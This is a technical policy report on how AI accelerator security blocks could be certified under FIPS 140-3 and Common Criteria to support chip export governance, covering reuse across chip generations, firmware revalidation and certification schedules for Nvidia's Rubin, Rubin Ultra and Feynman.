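NIST's late November 2026 lists of products under test and in review do not include any of these chips by name: Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, AMD's MI350 and MI400 families, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend series. The closest AMD product, under test since August 2025, is Versal, a family of chips that combine processors with reprogrammable circuits.

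Probably no Blackwell GPU has a certificate yet. None appears on the lists of modules under test from October 2025, November 2025 or February 2026, or among the modules at NIST in February and July 2026. A Blackwell GPU could have been certified without appearing there only if its entry was hidden or it had its certificate by early 2026. Early 2026 was about a year after the first Blackwell shipment, and the queue alone could take that long at the time.

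Absence from the lists is still weak evidence that a maker is doing nothing. Listing is voluntary, and according to NIST the maker and the laboratory decide on it together. A maker may not want to reveal an unreleased product or let customers see a slow validation. The number of hidden modules gives some idea of how many accelerators could be missing. On 20 November 2026, ten of the 183 modules at NIST were hidden, so at most ten could have been unnamed accelerators. On the list of modules under test, hidden modules fell from 17 of 246 in October 2025 to one of 226 in late November 2026. This second count may be too low, because NIST may not know about modules whose makers never asked for a listing.

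Some names would also mean nothing to an outsider. Google has had modules called River and Knuckle on the lists, and Microsoft has one called SBP. A security block for an accelerator could be listed under a similar code name without outsiders recognizing it.

Some of the modules that do appear may have stalled. Five modules with dates in March 2024 were still under test on 28 November 2026, after 32 months. Two of them are Marvell's Level 3 security blocks, which are designed to go inside larger chips and so resemble what an accelerator would need. These two might be difficult projects that will eventually succeed, or Marvell might have given up on them.

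When a maker gives up, the module eventually disappears from the lists without explanation, just as a certified one does. A certified module can still be traced through NIST's database, but an abandoned one appears only in old copies of the lists. Average times calculated from certificates therefore leave out failed attempts, some of which may have lasted longer than any successful one. To measure the failure rate for accelerators, a government would have to require makers to report when each attempt began and how it ended.

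## Choosing a certified part that outlasts one chip generation

If a maker that releases an accelerator every year carries the same security block from one chip to the next, a laboratory can reuse most of its review of the block's design. The laboratory must still test each new chip, because a certificate covers exact hardware and a block can behave differently when made with a new process. Reuse should shorten a Common Criteria evaluation from the middle estimate of 15 months towards the low estimate of six. About four of those six months come after the first finished silicon, and reuse does little to shorten them.

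### Where to draw the boundary

The maker can draw the certified boundary around the whole accelerator, a security block inside it, or a separate security chip on the same board.

| Boundary | What changes in the next generation | What the laboratory must examine again | Main weakness for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole accelerator | Most of what is inside the boundary | Almost everything | Too large for a deep examination |
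| Security block inside the accelerator | The chip around the block, and often the manufacturing process | The block in its new silicon, its random numbers and its connections | The certificate does not cover functions outside the block |
| Separate security chip | Possibly nothing inside the boundary | The connection between the two chips | An attacker can separate the chips |

A boundary around the whole accelerator works better for small variants than for new generations. FIPS 140-3 lets one certificate cover several similar pieces of hardware, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* lists how much testing each kind of difference requires. A change in the amount of working memory requires only a parts list. If AMD's MI450X and MI455X differed only in memory, they could probably share a certificate with little extra testing. But NIST's tables do not cover differences between computing chips,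 which are the main change in a new generation.

A separate security chip can outlast several generations of accelerators because its maker doesn't have to redesign it when the accelerator changes. Axiado makes a control chip for server boards and has demonstrated it with two generations of AMD server processors, Genoa and Turin. According to NIST, two of Axiado's chips have been in FIPS testing since April 2026.

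But board chips have their own release cycles. Hewlett Packard Enterprise put the secure enclave of iLO 7, its server management controller, into testing in June 2025. The iLO 8 enclave entered testing in October 2026, while the iLO 7 enclave was still at the laboratory.

The connection between the two chips is also easy to attack. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust, a physical attacker with reasonable skill can bypass the checks of a separate root of trust by placing a device on the wiring. A smuggler could also take the accelerator abroad and leave the security chip behind to answer the location check. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to be unable to work without its own security chip. This would require a trusted circuit inside the accelerator, which would also need certification. For chip governance, a security block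 inside the accelerator is therefore usually the better choice.

### Building on a certified component

Smart-card makers avoid repeated work through composite evaluation, which reuses the results for an already certified component. This component is usually a chip, and the new part is the software that runs on it.

1. A laboratory evaluates the chip, and a certification body certifies it.
2. The laboratory summarises the attacks it tried and any weaknesses that remain. The chipmaker gives software developers rules for using the chip safely, such as performing an important check twice.
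3. The software developer follows those rules and writes a security target that is consistent with the chip's.
4. A laboratory evaluates the software, checks that the developer followed the rules, and attacks the finished combination.
5. The certification body issues a certificate for the combination.

Makers rarely publish how much time composite evaluation saves. If certifying a smart card takes six months with a certified chip and a year without one, the saving is about half.

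An accelerator maker could use the same method for firmware. It would get the security block certified as hardware, then have the location check evaluated as software on top of it. If the maker later changed only the location check, the results for the block would remain valid.

The method helps less when the block moves to a new accelerator. New smart-card software can run on the same chip model that the laboratory attacked, but a block in a new accelerator is new silicon, even if its design is identical.

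The most suitable set of requirements for a block of this kind is PP-0117, the protection profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. Eurosmart (2023), an association of digital security companies, developed it because the lack of such a profile had been a major barrier to adoption. The working group included chip developers, laboratories and certification bodies. According to Eurosmart, the subsystem works in isolation from the rest of the chip.

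The profile also differs from the older one for smart-card chips in ways that suit an accelerator. Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* lists support for memory outside the subsystem as a main difference. A small block in a large chip may have to store some of its data in that external memory.

The official record from Germany's certification body, BSI (2023), lists the required depth as EAL4 with four additions: stronger protection of development sites, a process for fixing reported flaws, more detailed testing, and attack testing at AVA_VAN.5. BSI certified the current version in December 2023, and it is valid until December 2033. A maker that started in early 2027 could therefore use it for six or seven yearly products.

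In a statement published by Eurosmart, BSI described the benefit of such reuse as "Do once, use many", and said that phones, connected devices and cars already contain products that meet the profile. Although these products share a set of requirements, each still needs its own evaluation and certificate. An accelerator maker could reuse its security target and design documents with small changes, but the laboratory would have to attack each new chip.

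### Moving a block to a new chip under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 has a route called "Port Sub Chip" for a cryptographic block that moves from one chip to another. NIST's 2025 management manual allows it if the CMVP has already validated the block inside an earlier chip. It works as follows:

1. The laboratory confirms that the block has no security-relevant changes. The maker may change code only where the new chip requires it, and may not add even unrelated bug fixes.
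2. If the block contains its own source of random numbers, NIST must certify that source for the new chip before the laboratory submits its report.
3. If the maker has recompiled the block's circuits from source code for the new chip, the laboratory retests the cryptographic algorithms. It can skip this step if it originally tested them in a simulator and the circuit code has not changed.
4. After the factory has made the chip, the laboratory runs a full set of regression tests to check that the block still works correctly.
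5. The laboratory examines the new chip's interfaces, version control and user guidance, and checks its physical security at Level 1.
6. The maker writes a new security policy, and the CMVP issues a new certificate that names the chip, the block and the firmware.

The maker can prepare much of this early but can't run the regression tests until the silicon is finished. The random-number source deserves the most attention because a delay there holds up the whole submission, as the developers of the Go module found.

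On a yearly release cycle, the second chip may also be ready before the first validation is finished. Recent hardware cases suggest that a first validation takes 11 to 20 months. If testing starts when the first chip's silicon is ready, the second chip's silicon arrives 12 months later. If validation took 20 months, the maker would have to wait another eight months to submit the second chip as a port. Later generations would not have this problem as long as the block stayed the same.

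NXP, which makes processors for cars and industrial equipment, may be in this position. Its EdgeLock security enclave entered testing on the i.MX91 processor in November 2024 and on the i.MX95 in August 2026. Both evaluations were still with the laboratory on 28 November 2026. Unless an earlier version of the enclave has a certificate, NXP cannot use the port route for either processor yet.

A maker can reduce the wait by submitting related chips together. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* shows that AMD's security coprocessor received one certificate for the Strix Halo chip on 8 April 2026 and another, covering both Strix 1 and Krackan 1, two days later. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) records a February 2026 rule change that lets one certificate cover several blocks of this kind if they meet NIST's conditions.

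Chipmakers often return to the CMVP even when they reuse a part. In mid-2026, sec-certs listed AMD's coprocessor as awaiting review in two more chips. Qualcomm's random number generator received certificates in April and May 2026, and two more modules with the same name were in review on 30 November, according to NIST. Qualcomm may have reused much of the earlier work, but it still needed a separate approval each time.

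If a maker redesigns part of the block, it can no longer use the port route but may still avoid a full validation by submitting an update. The 30% limit on updates applies separately to each kind of security feature, so changing two of ten security services, for example, counts as 20%. An update mainly saves laboratory work, because updates wait in the same queue as new modules.

### What a new manufacturing process changes

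The main objection to reuse is that the same circuit may be easier to attack when made with a new manufacturing process. A new process changes the transistors, the wiring and often the voltage. A defence that hid a secret key from power measurements in the old chip may hide it less well in the new one. A brief change in voltage that did nothing to the old chip might make the new one skip a security check.

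Chip designers would like to use one random number generator in many products, but the physical noise it measures depends heavily on the manufacturing process, voltage, temperature and layout, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating FIPS 140-3*. If the noise became more predictable, an attacker might be able to guess the keys made from it.

FIPS 140-3 handles random number generation well, because it requires a new certificate for a block's internal noise source when the block is ported. After 31 December 2026, laboratories must also evaluate physical noise sources under several operating conditions, so a maker that ports a block in 2027 should expect more noise source testing than in the past.

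The port rule is much weaker on physical attacks. Level 1 requires little more than ordinary production-quality parts, and the rule does not list power measurement among the subjects to re-examine, so a port could succeed without anyone testing whether the new chip leaks its keys. The certificate would be useful for showing that the cryptography works in the new chip, but it would not resolve the objection.

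A block inside a chip can be certified at a higher level, and Samsung received a Level 2 certificate for one in April 2026. NIST does not let makers claim that modules with different boundaries have equivalent physical security, but in September 2025 it issued guidance on when laboratories can reuse physical test evidence. Before fixing a launch date, a maker that wants Level 2 or above should agree with its laboratory on which tests it must repeat.

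In a Common Criteria evaluation at AVA_VAN.5, evaluators can reuse their understanding of the design and their list of promising attacks, but they need to try the important attacks again on the new chip.

Under jtsec's plan, the repeated attack testing and the certifier's review would take about 15 weeks. If finished silicon arrived six months before volume shipment, the certificate could come about 11 weeks before shipment. A new block whose documents were ready could meet the same schedule if nothing went wrong. Reusing a certified block mainly makes problems less likely, because evaluators have already found the mistakes in the design. The reused block could still have a new physical weakness, and fixing it could require new silicon.

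The maker can avoid the objection altogether by keeping the silicon the same. Large accelerators already combine several dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, so a maker could put the security block on its own small die and keep making that die with the old process for several generations. This die would be harder to remove than a chip on the board, but evaluators would still have to attack its connection to the computing dies.

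Some refreshes may keep the same silicon. The Next Platform's description of Rubin Ultra suggests that Nvidia will reuse the Rubin GPU dies, with four in a package instead of two. If so, the results of earlier attack tests on a security block in each die would remain useful, and the laboratory could concentrate on the new package.

### Caliptra, an open design for reuse

Caliptra is the most prominent attempt to give many data-centre chips the same root of trust. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and Nvidia joined later, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. Those four companies lead the project, and anyone can use the design. It gives each chip an identity, records which firmware the chip has loaded, and signs reports that a remote party can check.

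It is hard to establish which accelerators contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centres. But neither *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the CHIPS Alliance project, nor the conference programme from CHIPS Alliance (2026) names an accelerator or processor on sale that includes it. AMD and Nvidia have leading roles in the project, but that does not show that AMD's MI455X or Nvidia's Rubin contains the design. Axiado says that its board chip does, so the tests of Axiado's chips may produce one of the first certificates for a product with Caliptra inside. A planner should ask an accelerator's maker which version of Caliptra, if any, it uses.

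Caliptra itself has no FIPS certificate. The 2025 presentation calls it "FIPS 140-3 Ready" and "CMVP capable", which means its developers expect that a chip containing it can pass. Reviewers have audited its circuit code and firmware under a security programme run by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. No module named Caliptra appears on NIST's lists of 28 and 30 November 2026, though a chipmaker could have submitted one under another name.

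The design changes faster than accelerators do. The project's roadmap gives these dates:

| Version | Date | Time since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | 7 months |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | 7 months |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | 5 months |

By August 2026 the project was preparing talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware at start-up. Some changes affect security directly, such as the signature method added in version 2.0, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A maker that adopted the latest version for every chip would lose the port route each time the cryptography changed. To benefit from reuse, it would have to stay with one version for several chip generations and go without newer features in the meantime.

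Even with a shared design, each chipmaker still has to do the work that depends most on the manufacturing process. CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use the Caliptra code without modification, so laboratories could become familiar with it and review it faster. But each maker supplies its own memory, noise source and fuses for storing secrets. The specification also excludes certification, physical countermeasures and adaptation to a particular factory's process. Two companies that used identical code would still need separate certificates, and one company's chip might resist attacks much better than the other's.

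The specification's list of attacks is too narrow to cover smuggling. It strongly recommends defences against power measurement and voltage changes, but excludes attacks that open the chip's package. Evaluators at AVA_VAN.5 would try such attacks, and a smuggler might too. A chipmaker would have to add its own defences against them before seeking that level.

Companies also sell root-of-trust designs that already have certificates. Rambus, for example, has a FIPS 140-3 certificate for its RT-660. A chipmaker that uses the design still needs its own certificate, but Rambus says getting one takes significantly less time. Rambus is the seller, but its claim is plausible because the laboratory's earlier questions about the design have already been answered.

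### Which governance functions fit inside the block

A certified block can support a governance mechanism across chip generations only if it contains the parts that the mechanism depends on. A location check comes close to meeting this condition, but a computation meter and a limit on chip-to-chip links do not.

In a location check, the block signs a random number from a server, and the server measures the delay. The block can hold the key and sign without help from the computing cores, so their number and speed do not matter when the maker moves the block to a new accelerator. The laboratory does have to confirm that the key is still safe and that the block still cannot be separated from the accelerator.

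The time the block takes to sign could still change between generations. Each millisecond of delay adds about 150 kilometres to the possible distance. If the server subtracts the five milliseconds that the old chip takes to sign, but the new chip needs only three, the new chip could be 300 kilometres further away than the server calculates. The server can avoid this error by subtracting nothing and accepting a less precise limit on the distance. The same certified block would then work in any generation.

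A limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth would restrict how well exported accelerators can work together on a large model. Suppose a rule allows 600 gigabytes per second in total, and each link carries 100. If links could not carry data without an encryption key, the security block could enforce the limit by giving keys to only six of them. If the next generation's links carried 200 gigabytes per second, six links would provide 1,200, twice the limit. The block would then have to give keys to only three, even though its cryptography had not changed.

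Engineers from Marvell and Altera are developing a key-distribution system that could support such a limit. In this system, Caliptra would supply keys to a chip's other hardware, including the circuits that encrypt its network and processor connections. The engineers planned to release the first full version of the specification in October 2026. But for every chip generation, the laboratory would also have to check that the link circuits cannot send unencrypted data and that the chip has no other fast connection. This method could not have worked on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, because they do not encrypt the traffic between them.

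FIPS validation could fail to catch a change in connection speed. When port cards differ only in the number or speed of their connections, NIST treats the difference as irrelevant to security in its tables and requires only documents. That is sensible for encryption, which protects data equally well at any speed, but this rule would limit speed. A regulator would need a Common Criteria security target that named the limit and covered the link circuits.

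A computation meter depends even more on parts outside the security block. Suppose each GPU die counts its own operations, and the block adds the counts and signs the total. If Nvidia reused Rubin's firmware on Rubin Ultra and the firmware still read only two of the four counters, the meter would report half of the work when all the dies were equally busy, and the signature would still be valid. A new number format could cause a similar error if the old counters did not count operations in that format.

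A laboratory could catch such mistakes quickly by running a task of known size. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations, so for *n* = 10,000 the meter's count should rise by about two trillion. The laboratory would repeat the test for each number format and with every die in use.

Resistance to deliberate cheating is harder to test. Evaluators would have to try to stop a counter, reset it or alter its value on the way to the block, and most of the circuits involved would be new in each generation. If the block stayed the same, they would not have to examine the key and the signature again, but they would have to evaluate the count for every new architecture.

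## Keeping a certificate valid through firmware updates and fixes

Accelerator firmware changes several times a year, so a certificate can go out of date long before the next chip arrives. Each new version is uncertified until the certifier approves the change. This delay matters most when the new version fixes a serious flaw, because the certified version still has that flaw.

### How often the firmware changes

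Nvidia updated the H100's driver at least four times in the 14 months after it released the chip's confidential computing features for general use, or about once every three and a half months. The features were released in February 2024 with driver version 550.54.15 (Nvidia, 2024). Updates followed in June 2024 (550.90.07), October 2024 (550.127.05), January 2025 (550.144.03) and April 2025 (550.163.01). The driver runs on the server's main processor, but its package also contains firmware that it loads onto the GPU.

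Other firmware stays on the hardware permanently. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* mentions at least four versions for Hopper servers (1.6.0, 1.7.0, 1.7.1 and 1.8.0). Version 1.6.0 had a fault that could disconnect a GPU during start-up in a protected multi-GPU mode. Version 1.7.0 avoids the fault, and Nvidia now requires 1.7.0 or later for that mode. The server's management controller, which is outside the GPU, has its own firmware too. Nvidia says one update for its DGX H100 servers gave each controller a separate key for encrypting saved passwords, which is a real security improvement.

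NIST had the laboratory's report on the H100 for six to eight months before it issued the FIPS certificate. Even if the laboratory had tested the latest version, about two newer ones would have come out in that time at the pace of the driver updates above. An operator can check whether a particular GPU still matches the certificate by comparing its attestation report with the module's security policy.

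Operators can't always stay on the certified version or return to it. Nvidia does not support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on systems that use its confidential features. According to Nvidia's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*, the 580.126.16 driver will not start on some Hopper GPUs with older start-up firmware. Blocking old firmware is sensible because it stops attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw. But if 1.7.1 were the certified version, an operator who moved to 1.8.0 would have no certified version to run until the CMVP approved a newer one.

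### What FIPS 140-3 requires after a change

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) lists twelve types of submission, and an accredited laboratory has to handle all of them. The fees below are NIST's for 2026. "Regression tests" are tests repeated to confirm that unchanged functions still work.

| What has changed | NIST's code | Main work for the laboratory | NIST fee | Certificate and expiry date |
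|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details or wording | VUP | Paperwork | None | Same certificate, same date |
| Untested environments that the maker vouches for | VAOE | Paperwork | None | Same certificate, same date |
| Code or hardware with no effect on security | NSRL | Confirm that security is unaffected | $2,500 | Same certificate, same date |
| A test has become available for an existing algorithm | ALG | Algorithm test | $2,500 | Same certificate, same date |
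| The operating environment | OEUP | Algorithm and full regression tests | $2,500 | Same certificate, same date |
| The physical enclosure only | PHYS | Physical tests | $2,500 | Same certificate, same date |
| A fix for a publicly listed vulnerability | CVE | Test the fix, plus some regression tests | $2,500 | Same certificate, same date |
| A replacement for an algorithm that NIST is phasing out | TRNS | Test the change, plus some regression tests | $2,500 | New certificate, old date |
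| The company name on the product | RBND | Confirm that the module is identical | $2,500 | New certificate, old date |
| The chip around a certified block | PTSC | Full regression tests on the new chip | $2,500 | New certificate, old date |
| Less than 30% of the security features | UPDT | Test the change, plus full regression tests | $5,500 | New certificate, five more years |
| Anything larger, or a new module | Full submission | Everything | $16,000–19,000 | New certificate, five years |

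NIST's 2026 fee list also includes a $1,500 charge for a process called 90C, which is not among the twelve types in this archived edition of the manual.

Cost is rarely the obstacle, since four UPDT submissions a year would cost only $22,000 in NIST fees, plus laboratory charges. Time is harder to plan for, because NIST does not publish a typical duration for each submission type. UPDT submissions share the queue for new modules, so the planning range of four to eight months applies to them. The other types should be faster.

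Fixes for vulnerabilities are especially hard for outsiders to time because they amend an existing certificate and so do not appear on the Modules in Process list. Once reviewers were available, the Intel chip module took 91 days and the Amazon one took 48. A narrow fix should take no longer than a whole module, so one to three months at NIST seems a cautious guess.

Frequent firmware updates also make revalidation harder, because a maker must start from a version that already has a certificate, not one still in the queue. If it has released three updates since the certified version, the laboratory has to account for the changes in all three, and together they may exceed the 30% limit.

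The best way to avoid this work is to keep the certified firmware small and give it its own version number. If the certified boundary contains the whole GPU, even a change that only makes matrix multiplication faster creates a new version, which needs at least an NSRL submission. A boundary that contains only the root of trust lets the maker improve the rest of the firmware without updating the certificate.

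Under the manual, a laboratory can include some changes during the comment rounds, before the certificate is issued. They must be changes that would qualify after certification as a vulnerability fix or as having no effect on security. A flaw found during these rounds therefore doesn't necessarily mean restarting the certification process.

### Renewing a FIPS certificate

A maker can use a UPDT submission to renew a certificate for five years even if the module has not changed. The module must then meet all NIST guidance in force on the day of submission. NIST last revised this guidance on 20 November 2026. Old silicon may be unable to meet a newer requirement, such as one concerning a self-test that firmware cannot change. A vulnerability fix is easier in this respect because the module generally has to meet only the guidance that applied when the laboratory first submitted the module.

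Moving a certified block to a new chip does not restart the five years. If the CMVP certified a block in January 2027 and the maker ported it to a chip launched in January 2030, the new chip's certificate would last only two years, and many of those chips would still be working years after it expired. A maker that relies on ports should schedule a UPDT submission every few years and start each one about a year before the current certificate expires.

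A certificate can also leave the active list early if NIST withdraws its approval of an algorithm. Under the 2025 manual, a maker that submits a compliant replacement before the deadline normally keeps its module on the active list while the CMVP reviews the change.

### What Common Criteria requires after a change

Common Criteria classifies changes as minor or major. The maker writes an impact analysis that describes each change and its effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it records them in a maintenance report without a new evaluation. A major change needs a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse any results the change has not affected.

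Under EUCC, the European certification scheme, major changes include any change to the evaluated product "to resolve an exploitable vulnerability", according to an amendment on EUR-Lex. Several minor changes can also count as a major one if their combined effect on security is large. Changes to the maker's development sites may be minor, although some require a partial evaluation, according to EUR-Lex. Taken alone, these rules would put urgent security fixes to firmware through the slowest procedure.

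The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up EUCC, offers a way round this. A maker can ask the laboratory to evaluate its process for developing and installing patches as part of the original certification. Afterwards, the maker can release patches through that process, and has five working days to take the next step:

| What the patch changes | What the maker does | What happens to the certificate |
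|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the evaluated part of the product | Reports the patch to the certification body | No change |
| Something minor that the parties defined in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body issues a new version |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security | Sends the patch for re-evaluation, and may install it in the meantime | The certification body acts on the re-evaluation |

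The patch process is optional, and a maker that leaves it out to simplify its first evaluation loses the quick route for critical fixes.

A certificate can also be renewed without changing the product. Under the EUCC rules as reproduced by Lexaris, the holder can request a review once the certificate has nine months or less left, and the laboratory can reassess the unchanged product. If reassessment took as long as the attack testing and certifier's review in jtsec's plan, it would be done in about 15 weeks, well within the nine months. The product could still fail, since attacks may have improved a great deal in five years.

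### A serious flaw one month after certification

Suppose an accelerator's security block receives its certificate on 1 March. On 1 April, a researcher finds a firmware flaw that lets an attacker copy the key used in the location check. The maker releases a patch on 10 April, and the laboratory and certifier need three months to approve it. Until 10 July, the operator can run either the certified version with the flaw or the patched version without a certificate.

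Under FIPS 140-3, the patched version is not validated, while the flawed one keeps its certificate for the time being. Still, NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026) strongly recommends patching first and revalidating afterwards. NIST leaves the decision to each organisation because the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

The maker then uses the CVE route, named after the public list of known vulnerabilities. The laboratory checks that the security changes only fix the flaw, and repeats the relevant tests. When the CMVP approves the patch, it adds the new version to the certificate and normally removes the old one, which in effect revokes that version's certification. An operator who waited for approval would therefore have run a vulnerable chip for three months and would still have to install the patch in July.

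The maker should make sure the flaw has a CVE number. NIST's advice on patches says the expedited process also covers other security-relevant bug fixes, but the 2025 manual describes it only for CVEs. According to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, NIST used to waive its fee for these fixes under FIPS 140-2 to encourage patching. The current fee of $2,500 is too small to discourage a large chipmaker.

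Under EUCC, if the laboratory had evaluated the maker's patch process before March, the maker could install the critical fix on 10 April and send it for re-evaluation within five working days. Otherwise the fix would be an ordinary major change, and the patched version would have no certificate until the re-evaluation ended. Meanwhile, the certification body could suspend the certificate for the flawed version.

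A regulator that checks chips remotely could make the operator's choice worse. If it accepted an attestation report only when the firmware matched the certified version, then from April to July it would reject the patched chips and accept the vulnerable ones. To avoid this, it would need a separate list of approved emergency patches and a date after which it stopped accepting the flawed version.

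Patching also does not stop an attacker from using keys they have already copied. The maker would have to replace those keys or stop trusting the affected chips, and a new certificate would not show whether the maker had done either.

If the flaw were in the silicon, there might be no patch to approve. NIST and its Canadian counterpart would investigate with the laboratory, then revoke the certificate, attach a warning to it or leave it unchanged. They consider how severe the problem is, how soon the maker can correct it and whether the maker reported it voluntarily.

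Delays in approving patches can matter more than a late first certificate. If one serious flaw appeared each year and each approval took three months, an operator who installed every patch immediately would run uncertified firmware for about a quarter of the chip's working life. In the earlier example, a first certificate that arrived a year late left only 5% of working time uncertified.

### Flaws in certified products

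Serious flaws turn up in products that passed demanding evaluations. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys, Svenda and colleagues, 2017) showed that a widely used library for security chips generated weak cryptographic keys. Devices containing the library, including identity cards and passports, had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported a different flaw in a library from the chipmaker Infineon, which an attacker can exploit only with physical access to the device. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis.

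The 80 evaluations show a risk of reusing a certified block from one generation to the next. Any mistake that the first laboratory missed is reused with the block, and later laboratories may also miss it if they rely on the earlier analysis.

Two studies from the sec-certs project look at certificates in bulk. *sec-certs* (Janovsky and colleagues, 2024) used software to analyse tens of thousands of Common Criteria documents and match certified products with known vulnerabilities. It found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, but this does not prove that the requirements prevented flaws. Outside researchers find it harder to obtain and study a smart card than ordinary software, so highly certified products may also have more unreported flaws.

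The project's *Chain of Trust* (2024) mapped references among 5,394 certificates and identified about a dozen certified components on which at least 10% of all the certified products rely. A flaw in one of these could affect hundreds of products at once. Similarly, if several accelerator makers adopted the same root of trust, they might all need urgent revalidation in the same month if it had a flaw.

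Physical attacks show a different limit of certification. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could also undermine the confidential computing mode of Nvidia GPUs. The makers had excluded this kind of attack from the threats their products were meant to resist.

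A certificate can remain valid after a vulnerability is discovered. Under FIPS 140-3, a vulnerability counts as security-relevant only if it affects how the module meets the standard's requirements. If those requirements, or a product's Common Criteria security target, don't cover the attack, the maker may have nothing to revalidate, even though a smuggler could now forge the chip's reports. The threats listed in the original certification therefore matter more than the speed of any later update.

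### Reviewing each firmware release

The Open Compute Project's SAFE programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) offers a security review that can keep up with firmware updates. The project launched it in 2023 with support from Microsoft and Google, which run thousands of devices from many makers and did not want each customer to repeat the same audit. The maker hires an approved security firm to examine the design and source code. The firm then signs a short report that lists any remaining vulnerabilities and identifies the firmware by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the code changes.

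A customer can compare the hash in the review report with the one in a chip's attestation report to confirm that the chip runs the reviewed code. For the next release, the firm can concentrate on what has changed. There is no government queue after the review, so the time depends mainly on the size of the update and whether reviewers are free. In the example above, a SAFE review could give the operator independent evidence about the patch in April or May, while formal approval was still under way.

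SAFE leaves out much of what a government would want from a certificate. No public body checks the reviewers' work or decides whether the product passes, and customers see only the short report. Reviewers also can't tell from source code how well the finished chip resists an attacker who opens its package. SAFE therefore suits frequent firmware changes on hardware that a laboratory has already tested against attack.

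## Building the schedule and writing the requirement

A maker that reuses a certified security block could have a new accelerator certified about two and a half months before volume shipment. If it instead waits until launch and then certifies the whole chip, it can expect the certificate about 20 months after shipment, when the next product is already on sale. Requiring certified chips at launch is therefore realistic only once makers have a certified block to reuse.

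### Schedules for Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Nvidia began shipping Rubin between August and October 2026 and plans to ship Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. The schedules below assume that each chip first ships at the start of September and that finished silicon arrives six months earlier. They also assume that Rubin and Feynman sell for two years, that Rubin Ultra sells for one because Feynman should soon replace it, and that every chip works for five years.

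In the whole-chip plan, the maker starts a FIPS 140-3 validation of the entire GPU on the day of first shipment. This takes 20 months, the top of the hardware range given earlier, because so much of the chip is inside the boundary. In the new-block plan, the maker starts preparing a security block for certification when the first silicon arrives. This takes 15 months, the middle estimate for Common Criteria and close to the middle of the FIPS range. In the reused-block plan, the maker uses a block already certified in an earlier chip, so the laboratory only repeats its attacks on the new silicon and the certifier reviews the results. The two steps together take 15 weeks.

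| Plan | Chip | Work starts | Certificate | Certification lag | Units sold uncertified | Working time uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | Rubin | September 2026 | May 2028 | 20 months | 83% | 14% |
| Whole chip | Rubin Ultra | September 2027 | May 2029 | 20 months | 100% | 23% |
| Whole chip | Feynman | September 2028 | May 2030 | 20 months | 83% | 14% |
| New block | Rubin | March 2026 | June 2027 | 9 months | 38% | 3% |
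| New block | Rubin Ultra | March 2027 | June 2028 | 9 months | 75% | 6% |
| New block | Feynman | March 2028 | June 2029 | 9 months | 38% | 3% |
| Reused block | Rubin Ultra | March 2027 | June 2027 | −2.5 months | 0% | 0% |
| Reused block | Feynman | March 2028 | June 2028 | −2.5 months | 0% | 0% |

Rubin has no reused-block row because no earlier Nvidia GPU is known to have a separately certified block. The Rubin Ultra row is also optimistic, since it requires a block in Rubin to be certified by mid-2027.

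Most of the new-block plan's lag comes from paperwork. If the maker wrote its documents while designing the chip, starting about 14 months before shipment, the lag would fall from nine months to one. Getting the finished silicon to the laboratory a month sooner would remove that last month.

The whole-chip plan could easily go worse than the table shows. The H100 took 29 months from its first listing at NIST to its certificate. At that pace, every Rubin would be sold before the certificate arrived, and 28% of the chips' working time would be uncertified.

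Sales may also be concentrated in a shorter period than the table assumes. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from makers' revenue and prices. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, was bringing in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, about half a year after Blackwell Ultra first shipped in volume. The original Blackwell had therefore led Nvidia's sales for a year at most. If Rubin Ultra replaces Rubin as quickly, a nine-month lag would miss about 75% of Rubin units instead of 38%. The working-time figures depend more on service life, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts at three to six years. If chips last three years, the whole-chip plan would leave 23% of Rubin's working time uncertified instead of 14%.

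### A project that starts in January 2027

It is too late to certify Rubin on time, but a maker in Nvidia's position could still have Feynman certified by its launch. Suppose the maker starts a Common Criteria evaluation of Rubin's security block in January 2027 and finishes 15 months later, in April 2028. If Rubin Ultra uses the same dies, as its published design suggests, the laboratory could test both packages in one project.

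Rubin's certificate would then be 19 months late. 79% of units would be sold before certification, and 13% of working time would be uncertified. Rubin Ultra's certificate would be seven months late, with 58% of units sold before certification and 3% of working time uncertified. Feynman's silicon would arrive in March 2028, and another 15 weeks of work after the April certificate would finish in mid-July, about six weeks before shipment.

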